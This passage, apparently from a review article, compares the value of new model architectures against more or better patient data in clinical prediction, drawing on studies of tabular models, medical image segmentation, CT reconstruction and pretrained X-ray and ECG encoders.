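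Eriksson and colleagues trained the models on sets of 38 different sizes, from 20 to 700 patients. The AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.593 with 20 patients to 0.674 with 120, 0.689 with 200, 0.699 with 300 and 0.705 with 400. They judged by eye that the plateau began at about 400 patients. A fitted power law predicted little further improvement up to 2,000 patients.

The plateau comes partly from counting patients instead of doublings, since doubling from 200 to 400 patients still added 0.016. If later doublings added as much, which is optimistic, going from 700 to 2,000 patients would add about 0.024. That gain might be worthwhile, but the hospital operated on only about 42 of these children a year and would need nearly three decades to reach 2,000.

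Choosing which predictors to include did help. The models improved as the researchers added predictors that each had a significant link with the outcome, and got worse when they added the rest. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers appear to have checked for those links in the whole group, including the children later held out for testing.

The largest effect in the study came from moving a model between hospitals. Another team had published an XGBoost model for the same task, trained on a group of similar size and characteristics. Its AUC was 0.73 to 0.74 on its original patients but 0.62 on the London children, where its accuracy of 63% was lower than that of predicting success for everyone. In the original study, the model's AUC was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, so the gain from the architecture was much smaller than the loss of more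 than 0.10 at a new hospital.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that neither complex models nor thousands more patients are likely to improve these predictions much, and that the field needs new kinds of data, such as quantitative measurements from MRI scans and brain-wave recordings. This fits their curves, but they did not test it. Complex models may also help more once such measurements are available, although the only imaging study they knew of that compared complex models with simpler ones found no difference.

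### Half a million dialysis patients

Small samples can't explain every case where simple and complex models perform about equally well. *Advanced artificial intelligence vs simpler models for 1-year death prediction* (K, Flythe and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression, boosting and transformers for predicting deaths among more than 500,000 people on haemodialysis for kidney failure, using training sets of 500 to 490,197 cases. With the full training set, the transformer had an AUC of 0.8568 and boosting had 0.8598.

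The researchers also varied the predictors, from measurements at the last visit to the patient's full history. Information about change over time improved every model's predictions. For a team that has recorded only the latest values, adding earlier ones may therefore be a better use of effort than changing the architecture.

K and colleagues conclude that transformers need large datasets to outperform boosting. However, the transformer's AUC was still 0.003 lower than boosting's at the largest dataset size, so the result doesn't show how many patients it would need to outperform boosting. The result also doesn't establish whether generative models of patient records, which are pretrained on far larger collections of patient histories, outperform boosting.

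### Pretrained models for small tables

Most of the evidence so far concerns models trained from scratch on each new dataset. TabPFN is a transformer for tables that its developers pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets, each with its own relationship between columns and outcome. A team gives it their labelled patients and the new patient's row, and it returns a prediction without further training, a method known as in-context learning. Because the model has already learned what relationships in tables tend to look like, it has less to learn from each new dataset, which should matter most when there are few patients. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025) recommended TabPFN for datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and expected boosted trees to do better on larger ones.

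Some clinical results support this. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* compared models on a small group of patients, using the same ten predictors and data splits for each. TabPFN had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. It also had the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. The AUCs varied so much between test portions that the order of the models is uncertain, but TabPFN's advantage of nearly 0.10 over logistic regression is far larger than any the flexible models achieved in the epilepsy study.

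The model that does better on an internal test can do worse at another hospital. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports that TabPFN beat XGBoost by 0.964 to 0.890 on an internal test and by 0.925 to 0.846 on patients from a different period. At an external site, XGBoost did better, by 0.912 to 0.858. The reported percentages are consistent with an external group of only 78 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that XGBoost transfers better, but it is a good reason not to choose between them on an internal test alone.

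Broader comparisons are less favourable to TabPFN. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) tested version 2.5 on 12 tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. It beat the best conventional model on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. This was a hard test because TabPFN had to beat whichever of 12 conventional models scored highest on each task, and a team choosing a model in advance wouldn't know which one that was. Shaktah and colleagues also list 21 earlier clinical comparisons. By their count, TabPFN won seven, conventional models won seven, and seven had mixed results.

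The number of patients explains part of this disagreement. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compared model families on samples of 1,000 to 50,000 patients from two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. With about 1,000 patients, the in-context models did best. As the samples grew, their gains levelled off sooner than those of neural networks trained on the task itself. Beyond about 10,000 patients, these networks matched or overtook several of the in-context models. Several in-context models also became less reliable as the number of columns increased from 10 to 500, with the least informative added last, while the best conventional models stayed fairly stable above 200 columns.

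Some in-context models handle large datasets by retrieving a limited set of similar past patients for each prediction. When records have hundreds of columns, many irrelevant to the outcome, the patients who look most similar may not be the most useful for predicting it. The same researchers trained a separate network to judge similarity by what matters for the outcome. The improvement grew from about 0.3% with the smallest samples to between 3% and 4% with larger ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that suits rare outcomes. Here, changing the model made additional patient data more useful. But the researchers were testing their own method and did not evaluate it at hospitals outside the training data.

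Newer versions have relaxed the size limit, and TabPFN-3 accepts up to a million training rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026). That does not mean it uses them well. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, report AUCs for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost on eight clinical datasets. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than XGBoost on a heart disease set of 270 patients (0.901 against 0.885) and a diabetes set of 768 (0.842 against 0.828). It had a lower AUC on 26,538 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV (0.792 against 0.819), and on 30,000 from eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

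Neither half of that pattern is well established. The heart disease test set, a fifth of the data, has only 54 patients, too few to establish a difference of 0.016. On the large datasets, Cannistraci and Vogt limited TabPFN-3's usual averaging over several predictions, which may have lowered its score. Across their wider collection of mostly non-clinical datasets, another pretrained model, TabFM, outperformed tuned boosted trees.

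In their main experiment, they replaced half of the transformer layers in eight pretrained models with a single linear step, and the median loss of AUC was at most 0.002. Depth therefore contributes little to these models' results on classification tasks. A team that gains accuracy by switching to TabPFN probably benefits more from the model's pretraining than from a deeper architecture, though the experiment did not directly separate the two effects.

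For a team with about 1,000 patients and a few dozen predictors, a pretrained tabular model is now worth trying alongside logistic regression and boosted trees, since it takes little effort compared with collecting data on another 1,000 patients. The case for it is weaker with tens of thousands of patients or hundreds of columns.

### Whether data quality matters more than either

Hu and colleagues recommend that teams spend less effort on choosing a model and more on the accuracy, completeness and consistency of their records. They cite a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, which found that machine learning had no advantage in AUC over logistic regression. They also note that 56 of the 71 studies used in that analysis did not report calibration.

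That analysis is good evidence that changing the model often helps little. It doesn't show that better data would help more, since two models may perform equally well because both already predict about as well as possible for those patients. It also predates the pretrained tabular models.

Hu and colleagues recommend recording new things about patients and recording the same things more accurately. The evidence is stronger for the first, which can reduce the lowest error any architecture can reach. The dialysis study supports this, because histories improved all three kinds of model. The translation experiments with corrupted text suggest that more accurate records can also matter a great deal, but Hu and colleagues' paper is a viewpoint and reports no experiment. A direct test would keep the patients and the model fixed, correct the errors in the records, and measure how much the predictions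 improve.

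## Evidence from supervised training on medical images

A row in a patient table holds perhaps thirty numbers that each mean something to a doctor, but a CT scan holds millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that individually carry almost no information about disease. The network has to learn how to combine the voxels, so an architecture that does this well could need much less training data. Most of the controlled comparisons concern segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ, vessel or tumour, and the Dice score measures how closely its outline matches an expert's.

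### New designs against a well-configured U-Net

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015, as still the dominant architecture for segmenting medical images. U-Net shrinks the image in steps to gather context, then enlarges it to draw the outline. In 2018, a group based at the German Cancer Research Center released nnU-Net, which keeps this basic design but examines each new dataset and automatically sets the voxel size, network depth, size of the image patches it trains on and training schedule.

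Six years later, some of the same researchers checked whether newer architectures had overtaken it. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained 19 models on six public datasets with five-fold cross-validation. Sixteen ran inside the nnU-Net framework, so they shared most of its recipe, and the other three ran in a rival framework, Auto3DSeg. The table gives average Dice scores for some of the models.

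| Dataset | Scans | Original nnU-Net | Best of four transformers | U-Mamba | U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | MedNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 0.831 | 0.820 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.847 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.821 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
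| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 489 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.860 | 0.883 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.896 |

None of the transformers beat the 2018 baseline on more than one dataset. U-Mamba, which adds layers that treat the image as a long sequence to relate distant parts of it, looked slightly better than the baseline. But when Isensee and colleagues removed those layers and kept everything else, no score changed by more than 0.0024. They attribute the gain that U-Mamba's developers had reported to shortcut connections that the rest of the network has and the original baseline lacked. *MambaSplit* (2026) describes a similar result in fluorescence microscopy. A U-Net trained with the same recipe as the Mamba network was about as accurate, though it took over three times as long to run.

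MedNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, beat the baseline on all six datasets. Part of its lead came from resampling every scan to cubic voxels. Isensee and colleagues applied the same resampling to a larger version of nnU-Net on three datasets, which closed about half of the gap to MedNeXt on BTCV and nearly all of it on ACDC and AMOS.

The choice of framework could matter far more than the choice of architecture. SwinUNETR, one of the transformers, had a Dice score of 0.813 on the kidney dataset in nnU-Net and 0.528 in Auto3DSeg. That gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the 16 models in nnU-Net. The Auto3DSeg version did worse even though it started from pretrained weights, the framework's default, while the nnU-Net version started from scratch.

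The study also allows a rough comparison between extra data and a new architecture. STU-Net, an enlarged U-Net, improved from 0.858 to 0.883 on the kidney dataset when the researchers first trained it on TotalSegmentator, a separate collection of labelled CT scans. Switching from STU-Net to MedNeXt without any extra scans had almost the same effect. On four other datasets, switching helped more than pretraining, although some of that advantage again comes from the voxels. On the sixth dataset, BraTS, the pretrained network failed to train properly at the default settings.

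Isensee and colleagues include developers of nnU-Net and MedNeXt, so they had an interest in the outcome. A framework built around U-Nets may also suit U-Nets best. They limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on datasets of this size, and expect that transformers may do better with more data.

### Benchmarks that cannot rank architectures

Some datasets are poor at separating good architectures from bad ones. Isensee and colleagues measured this by dividing the spread between methods by the spread within a method. The spread between methods is the standard deviation of the models' average Dice scores. The spread within a method is the standard deviation of one model's scores on the five test folds, averaged over all the models. If the ratio is below one, switching architectures typically changes the score by less than switching to a different fold of patients.

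The ratio was 4.74 for AMOS and 4.35 for KiTS, but only 0.94 for BTCV, where each fold has six patients. It was 1.27 for BraTS. BraTS has more than a thousand scans, so its scores are stable, but nearly every model scores about 0.91, which leaves little difference between models to detect.

These ratios depend on which models are compared. The three Auto3DSeg models scored far below most of the others, which widened the spread between methods. Without them, the ratio falls below one on BTCV, LiTS and BraTS, and to 1.02 on ACDC. It is still 4.77 on AMOS, but mostly because some of the transformers did badly there. Among the remaining 12 models, it is only about 1.2. A dataset can therefore be adequate for identifying a weak architecture but not for ranking the strong ones.

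The architectures may differ even when the ratio is low. Some folds contain harder patients, which lowers every model's score, and this variation counts as noise in the ratio. Because all the models used the same folds, comparing them fold by fold would cancel much of that variation and might reveal smaller differences.

The way researchers average the scores can also change which architecture ranks first. In *MedSegBenchmarker*, Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested up to 11 architectures on three datasets at two image resolutions. They calculated Dice scores from the same predictions in several ways, such as pooling all the pixels, which gives large structures more weight, or averaging over images. The top architecture changed with the scoring method in three of the six combinations of dataset and resolution. Resolution also affected the comparison. On images of bowel polyps, going from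 256 to 512 pixels a side raised one Mamba network's Dice score by 0.035 and lowered U-Net's by 0.021.

Larger surveys also found that most new designs bring little improvement on an internal test. *U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 variants of U-Net with the original and found that more than 80% had no statistically significant advantage on held-out images from the training datasets. *From Claims to Evidence* (2025) found no significant difference on most datasets between its three best networks, which included nnU-Net and a new Mamba design.

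### Whether a weak network wastes a large dataset

Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedNeXt-v2* that a team should not pick its network arbitrarily and spend its money on scans, even if standard networks differ little. They reviewed 11 projects that had trained segmentation networks on large collections and found that nine had not first compared backbones (the main network that learns the image features). Several had scaled up a backbone that already performed worse than others on small datasets.

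Roy and colleagues began with the comparison they recommend. They trained nine backbones from scratch on four datasets, and the average Dice score ranged from 0.813 for UNETR, a transformer, to 0.879 for their own MedNeXt-v2. The original nnU-Net scored 0.872 and the first version of MedNeXt 0.877. (The paper gives MedNeXt-v2's average as 0.880, but the four scores it lists average 0.879, which halves the lead over the first version.)

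They then pretrained MedNeXt-v2 on about 18,000 CT volumes with labelled organs, and adapted it and seven published pretrained models to six other datasets. Four architectures have results both when trained from scratch and after pretraining.

| Architecture | Dice from scratch | Volumes used in pretraining | Dice after pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.8057 | 1,228 | 0.8120 | 0.0063 |
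| ResEnc-L (a larger nnU-Net) | 0.8165 | 22,022 | 0.8255 | 0.0090 |
| MedNeXt-v1 | 0.8205 | 5,195 | 0.8247 | 0.0042 |
| MedNeXt-v2 | 0.8231 | about 18,000 | 0.8295 | 0.0064 |

Replacing nnU-Net with MedNeXt-v2 raised the Dice score by 0.0174 without any pretraining, about twice the largest gain from pretraining in the table. MedNeXt-v2 trained from scratch also did better than Vista3D (0.8101), an older convolutional design pretrained on 11,454 volumes. SegVol had the most pretraining data, 96,000 volumes, and the lowest score, 0.7237. It uses a transformer of the type that came last in the first comparison.

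The four architectures ranked in nearly the same order when trained from scratch as they did after pretraining, which supports the advice to compare backbones first. This doesn't show that a better backbone benefits more from a large dataset. The fairest comparison is between ResEnc-L and MedNeXt-v2, because their pretraining data were similar. MedNeXt-v2 led by 0.0066 from scratch and by 0.0040 after pretraining, so its lead remained but did not grow.

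Roy and colleagues also report that MedNeXt-v2, when adapted with bigger image patches, had a larger lead of 0.0115 over the pretrained ResEnc-L. The comparison is reasonable because ResEnc-L already used large patches, but most of the additional lead came from the recipe. Doubling the network's width roughly quadrupled its parameters and slightly lowered the score, to 0.8274.

We can't estimate a break-even data factor from this study, because none of its experiments varied the amount of pretraining data within one architecture. The collections also differ in which organs they label, so the last column of the table doesn't show how gains rise with collection size.

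### Break-even factors from learning curves

*Technical Considerations for Semantic Segmentation in MRI using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides an early estimate from knee cartilage scans. The researchers trained three convolutional networks on scans from 5, 15, 30 and 60 patients, three times each, and fitted a curve to each network's results. The curves predicted that DeepLabV3+ would need about 300 patients to reach a Dice score of 0.95, U-Net about 350 and SegNet about 440. The break-even factor for DeepLabV3+ is therefore about 1.2 against U-Net and 1.5 against SegNet.

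Those factors are uncertain because the fitted curves did not differ significantly and 300 patients is five times the largest training set. The formula also models the Dice score itself as a power of n, with no upper limit, so U-Net's curve would reach a perfect score at roughly 1,100 patients and then exceed it. The choice of loss mattered far more than the architecture. With all 60 patients, the three networks scored 0.88 or 0.89, but U-Net scored only 0.74 when the researchers trained it with a loss that weighted cartilage heavily.

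*A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (Lau, Szyjut and colleagues, 2026) measured the curves directly. It introduced CARDIAG, a set of 645 X-ray frames of the heart's arteries from 106 patients at five centres. A model has to outline the vessels and name each segment, which is difficult because the branches overlap and some segments are rare. Lau and colleagues trained 24 architectures on 437 frames and tested them on 148 frames from other patients at the same centres.

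Dice scores ranged from 0.280 to 0.456. The best model combined ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, with a DeepLabV3+ decoder, which turns image features into an outline. Lau and colleagues then retrained the leading architectures on 20%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the training frames. With half the frames, ConvNeXt V2 matched what most of the others achieved with all of them, so its break-even factor against those models is about two. Every architecture's scores were still rising as frames were added. At this dataset size, a team using one of the other models could expect a similar gain from switching to ConvNeXt V2 or from annotating another 437 frames, and a larger gain from doing both.

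The factor of two may partly reflect the training settings. All 24 models used the same learning rate, loss and augmentation, which Lau and colleagues warn may suit some architectures better than others. Every run on the learning curves also had 8,000 training steps, which favours networks that learn quickly.

The same network could score very differently with a different decoder. RepLKNet scored 0.280 with a DeepLab decoder, the lowest result of all, but 0.425 with another decoder. Switching ConvNeXt V2 to that other decoder lowered its score from 0.456 to 0.397. FPN, a design from 2017, finished third with 0.437. A team that had compared only one version of each network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which family was better.

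Lau and colleagues also trained four of the architectures on all but one of the five centres and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each centre. ConvNeXt V2 had the highest average score, 0.467, followed by FPN at 0.455. But FPN did slightly better at three centres, including the largest, which supplied 366 frames (0.398 against 0.380). Leaving out that centre shrinks the training set to 279 frames, which probably lowered every model's score. The smaller training set doesn't easily explain why ConvNeXt V2 lost its lead, since it had been ahead of most architectures with about 220 frames from familiar hospitals. Some of its advantage may therefore disappear at a new hospital, though the differences are small and one centre has only 11 frames.

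Other evidence suggests that learning curves in segmentation are often shallow. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.249 for outlining the heart on ultrasound. At that rate, doubling the number of images cuts the reducible error by only 16%, and an architecture that cut it by 10% would help as much as adding about 50% more images. A better architecture need not be bigger, since a U-Net in the same study did as well as or better than another network with almost ten times more parameters.

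### Rebuilding a CT volume from a few X-rays

The most detailed learning curve concerns a different task. Before a radiotherapy session, a scanner on the treatment machine circles the patient, takes hundreds of X-ray views and combines them into a three-dimensional image. Taking fewer views would expose the patient to less radiation, but the standard reconstruction method, a 1984 formula called FDK, then produces severe streaks. In *EUReCA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct the image from 8 to 100 views. The network receives the views and, as a reference, a rough FDK image calculated from them.

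Zhu and colleagues trained the network on nested subsets of 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 9,804 CT volumes, with simulated X-ray views, until each run stopped improving. They measured accuracy in decibels (dB) of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which an extra 3 dB means half the average squared error. In fitted lines, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.29 dB with each doubling of the training set, and it was still rising at the largest size. If the floor is negligible, this corresponds to an exponent of less than 0.1 for the squared error, so each doubling removes only about 5% or 6% of it.

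A separate experiment replaced the FDK image with zeros. Accuracy fell by 0.29 dB with 10 views, 0.53 dB with 20 and 0.95 dB with 50. Together, the two experiments give an estimate of how much additional training data would improve accuracy as much as the reference image does.

| X-ray views | Gain from 250 to 9,804 volumes | Average gain per doubling | Loss without the FDK image | Equivalent doublings | Break-even data factor |
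|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 dB | 0.25 dB | 0.29 dB | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.74 dB | 0.33 dB | 0.53 dB | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 1.67 dB | 0.32 dB | 0.95 dB | 3.0 | 8.1 |

With the fitted gains of 0.22 to 0.29 dB instead of these averages, the reference image is worth between one and just over four doublings, or 2 to 20 times the data. It is worth more with 50 views because the FDK image is better. The image adds the known geometry of the scanner, which the network would otherwise have to use less directly, but no new measurements, because the computer calculates it from the same X-rays. In this respect it resembles building the rotation rule into the molecular networks, although results at one training-set size cannot show whether it changes the scale or the exponent.

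The conversion into doublings is rough. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could account for part of the smaller differences. They removed the FDK image from a network trained on 1,000 volumes, and the drop in performance might be smaller with 9,804. The calculation also uses the learning curve of the complete network, but a break-even factor should be based on how fast the network without the image improves. Finally, they removed an input from a network designed to use it rather than replacing the architecture, and a network designed to work without the image might show a smaller drop.

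Zhu and colleagues also retrained rival architectures on the same scans, which is closer to actually replacing the architecture. The best rival, ILV, trailed EUReCA by 0.51 dB with 10 views and 1.35 dB with 20. By the averages in the table, those gaps are equal to about two and four doublings of the training data, respectively. However, the researchers adapted ILV themselves, and the two models differ in training recipe as well as architecture.

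Switching from simulated to real X-rays had a larger effect than adding training data. On 15 real patient scans, EUReCA still scored 0.56 dB higher than ILV with 10 views, but its score fell from 29.93 to 25.75 dB. That drop is about three times the gain from training on 39 times as many volumes. Part of it may come from the reference used for scoring, because the real scans had no true CT volume and were compared with the manufacturer's reconstruction from all the views.

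A curve that is still rising at 9,804 volumes may slow down with more data. In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022), a network for sharpening low-resolution images gained about 0.17 dB per doubling of the training set up to about 30,000 images, but only about 0.07 dB beyond 60,000. At the slower rate, another 1 dB would have required 1.6 billion images. A CT volume contains far more information than a single image, so EUReCA's curve could slow down at a quite different dataset size.

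### Where architecture made a difference

Both outcomes appear in the six datasets that Roy and colleagues used for their final tests, with the same networks and research team. The table gives Dice scores for the weakest and strongest of the four architectures they trained from scratch.

| Task | nnU-Net, from scratch | MedNeXt-v2, from scratch | nnU-Net, pretrained | MedNeXt-v2, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
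| Organs in children (CT) | 0.798 | 0.848 | 0.776 | 0.832 |
| Teeth and jaw (CT) | 0.856 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.893 |
| Brain metastases (MRI) | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Pancreas and its tumours (MRI) | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
| Knee tissues (MRI) | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Vertebrae (CT) | 0.966 | 0.971 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

The average over the six datasets hides large differences between them. For organs in children, changing the architecture raised the Dice score by 0.050, while pretraining lowered it for both networks. For brain metastases, changing the architecture made almost no difference, while pretraining added 0.025 for nnU-Net and 0.041 for MedNeXt-v2. For the knee, neither had any effect.

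One likely reason is how much a task depends on context. A tooth looks much like its neighbour, so a network has to use the tooth's position in the jaw to identify it. When Roy and colleagues enlarged the patches used to adapt MedNeXt-v2, the score rose from 0.893 to 0.918 for teeth and from 0.832 to 0.856 for children's organs, but fell slightly for brain metastases. Many metastases are tiny, and the problem there may be a shortage of varied examples, which a new architecture cannot supply. This explanation is less secure, because pretraining on scans of healthy organs supplies such examples only indirectly.

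Tang and colleagues found a related pattern among their 100 variants of U-Net, with the significant improvements clustered in tasks where the network has to compare a region with the tissue around it, such as finding a lesion in a breast ultrasound or a polyp in the bowel. The variants helped much less on images made up of small repeated patterns, such as cell nuclei. The researchers suggest that newer architectures help because they relate distant parts of an image, but did not test this explanation separately.

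The studies also differ in the quality of the baseline's recipe. In the nnU-Net comparison, the baseline had a recipe fitted to each dataset, and few newer designs beat it. The angiogram study used one fixed recipe for all its models, and U-Net scored 0.106 below the best one. MedNeXt had the best score on five of the six datasets in the nnU-Net comparison but came 13th of 24 on the angiograms. A ranking from one study is therefore a poor guide to another, though the recipe can't be the only cause because the tasks also differ. If a team's current network has never had a properly fitted recipe, a new architecture will probably look better than it is.

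Internal tests may also understate the benefit of a better architecture. Tang and colleagues tested their models on eight datasets that they had kept out of training but that had the same kind of image and the same task. Over a decade, the best variants improved by only 1% to 2% on average on the training datasets, but by more than 3% on the unseen ones. More than half of the variants that beat U-Net on unseen data did so significantly for most types of image. However, picking each year's best variant exaggerates progress, and some of the newer models started from pretrained weights, so architecture may not explain all of the gain. In the angiogram study, by contrast, the lead of ConvNeXt V2 over FPN shrank from 0.019 to 0.012 when the training data excluded the test centre.

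## Evidence from pretraining on millions of images and records

Most of the segmentation networks above learned from scans that an expert had outlined. Hospitals hold far more images and records that nobody has labelled for research, and a model can learn from these first through pretraining. In heart ultrasound, for example, one well-known public dataset has 10,030 annotated videos, while *EchoJEPA* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 18 million videos.

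### Two data sizes and two learning curves

A team that uses pretraining can add pretraining data or labelled cases for its own task, and each has its own learning curve. The team draws the first curve by pretraining on more and more data while keeping the labelled cases fixed, and the second by adding labelled cases while keeping the pretrained model fixed. If our hospital team has 5,000 labelled scans and another 200,000 unlabelled ones in its archive, it needs both curves to decide whether to pretrain on the archive or pay for more labels.

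Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, fitted both curves with one formula. They pretrained networks on waveforms from intensive-care monitors by hiding short stretches of signal and training the network to fill them in. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its output to predict eight outcomes, including sepsis, kidney injury and death. The formula for the average error (1 − AUC) is

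error = 1 / (2 + P^g / (A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)))

Here P is the number of labelled patients, D is the hours of pretraining and N is the number of parameters in the network. With no labelled patients, the error is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A larger network or longer pretraining shrinks the denominator under P^g, so the same number of labelled patients reduces the error further.

The fitted exponents were 0.296 for labelled patients and 0.050 for pretraining hours. If we ignore the network-size term, which is small for the larger networks, doubling the labelled patients helps as much as multiplying the pretraining hours by about 60. Pretraining can still be cheaper, because the monitors record waveforms automatically. The formula predicted the error to within half a percentage point on average when Li, Peng and colleagues held out one network size, pretraining length or patient count at a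 time. The formula sets no minimum error, so it can't hold for unlimited numbers of patients.

### Chest X-rays from one institution

Ilse and colleagues measured how performance on chest X-ray tasks changes with the amount of pretraining data. They took two public encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers for a smaller model to use) and continued pretraining them on nested subsets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. MedImageInsight (MI2) learns by matching each X-ray to its written report. RAD-DINO learns from images alone, partly by predicting hidden regions. After pretraining, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its output, using the same labelled images each time.

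They first tested the encoders on 20 categories of finding, such as rib fracture and fluid around the lungs, and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve. They fitted the formula score = α·x^k, where x is the number of pretraining images. The exponent k was 0.012 for MI2 and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. These exponents are so small that going from 30,000 to 3.5 million images, a factor of 117, raises the fitted score by only about 6% for MI2 and 2% for RAD-DINO. They describe a rising score, so they are not comparable with the exponent b in our formula for falling error.

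Some gains were larger than the average. MI2's score for rib fractures rose from 0.451 in the public version to 0.518 after pretraining on all 3.5 million images, and its score for a collapsed lung rose from 0.768 to 0.816. For some tasks, 30,000 of the hospital's own images were enough to beat the public encoders.

The ranking reversed for tubes and lines, such as chest drains and feeding tubes. The table compares the public encoders with the versions pretrained on all 3.5 million images.

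| Test | RAD-DINO, public | RAD-DINO, pretrained further | MI2, public | MI2, pretrained further | MI2, with tube labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, Mayo Clinic (precision-recall area) | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.527 |
| Outlining tubes, public dataset (distance, lower is better) | 33.7 | 25.8 | 54.1 | 41.1 | 36.5 |
| Reporting misplaced tubes, Mayo Clinic (F1 score) | 0.302 | 0.413 | 0.298 | 0.332 | 0.372 |
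| Findings, VinDr public dataset (precision-recall area) | 0.602 | 0.577 | 0.520 | 0.589 | 0.607 |

(The distance is the Hausdorff distance, which reflects the largest gap between two outlines. The averages in that row come from the paper's scores for four types of tube, because its own average column repeats the figures for one type. The F1 score combines the share of misplaced tubes that the model finds with the share of its alerts that are right.)

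The public versions are the most informative for a team choosing between more data and a new model. On findings, the public MI2 scored about the same as RAD-DINO did after training on 3.5 million X-rays from the hospital that supplied the test data. On outlining tubes, the public RAD-DINO beat MI2 even after MI2 trained on all of those X-rays. In both cases, choosing the right encoder for the task helped at least as much as training on millions of extra images.

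Ilse and colleagues also trained MI2 on structured labels alongside the reports, using GPT-4o to extract from each report which tubes the patient had. Adding the labels reduced the distance error in MI2's outlines of tubes by up to about a tenth and left its average score on findings almost unchanged. This required no new patients, and only 23% of the images contained a tube or line. The labels probably added information that millions of reports had not because reports often mention tubes only briefly.

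On VinDr, a public dataset from outside the Mayo Clinic, RAD-DINO got worse with more pretraining. Ilse and colleagues suspect that its original training data resembled VinDr more closely than the new data did, and that the network lost some of what it had learned. This would be a case of distribution shift between hospitals. MI2 improved on the same dataset. VinDr has only about 9,000 images, a tenth of them for testing, so the estimates of these changes are imprecise.

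We can't tell from this study how much of the gap between the encoders comes from architecture. MI2 has 360 million parameters and RAD-DINO has 87 million, and they also differ in transformer design, training objective and the data used to train them before the study began. The gap in exponents depends on the test. When the researchers connected each encoder to a language model that wrote full reports, the scores for findings rose roughly in parallel, which suggests the same exponent and a different scale.

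Training time also increased with dataset size along these curves. Ilse and colleagues trained both encoders for the same time at each size, but raised that time from 0.33 hours for 30,000 images to 40.83 hours for 3.5 million, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. This is plausible because the networks in the waveform study kept improving with repeated passes over the same recordings. Training on 100,000 images for 40 hours would help separate the two effects.

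Even if all of the gain came from the data, improving the model further just by adding images would be impractical. At an exponent of 0.012, raising MI2's average score from 0.528 to 0.58 would take about 2,500 times as many images, or nearly nine billion. Ilse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that teams identify the findings the model does badly on and collect data for those.

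### Separating architecture from training objective

Two studies of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, varied the architecture and the training objective more systematically. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, pretrained more than 120 models on up to 2.3 million ECGs. They compared a convolutional network (a ResNet) with a transformer. They also compared supervised pretraining on six diagnoses with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels.

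The supervised models give a clean comparison of architectures because both networks had the same labels and objective. On held-out patients from the same collection, the data exponent was 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.129 for the transformer, so doubling the data cut the reducible loss by 24% for the ResNet and 9% for the transformer. To halve it, the ResNet would need about six times as much data and the transformer more than 200 times as much. This is some of the best medical evidence that an architecture can change the exponent, though each estimate depends on a fitted loss floor.

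On outside datasets, the pretraining objective mattered more. Li, Bonassi and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output for tasks such as detecting structural heart disease. The average data exponent was 16 times larger with self-supervised than with supervised pretraining for the transformer, and four times larger for the ResNet. This means that adding unlabelled ECGs kept improving results on other tasks, while adding ECGs labelled with the same six diagnoses did little. They describe self-supervised pretraining as up to 16 times more data-efficient, but a ratio of exponents does not mean that a team needs a sixteenth of the data.

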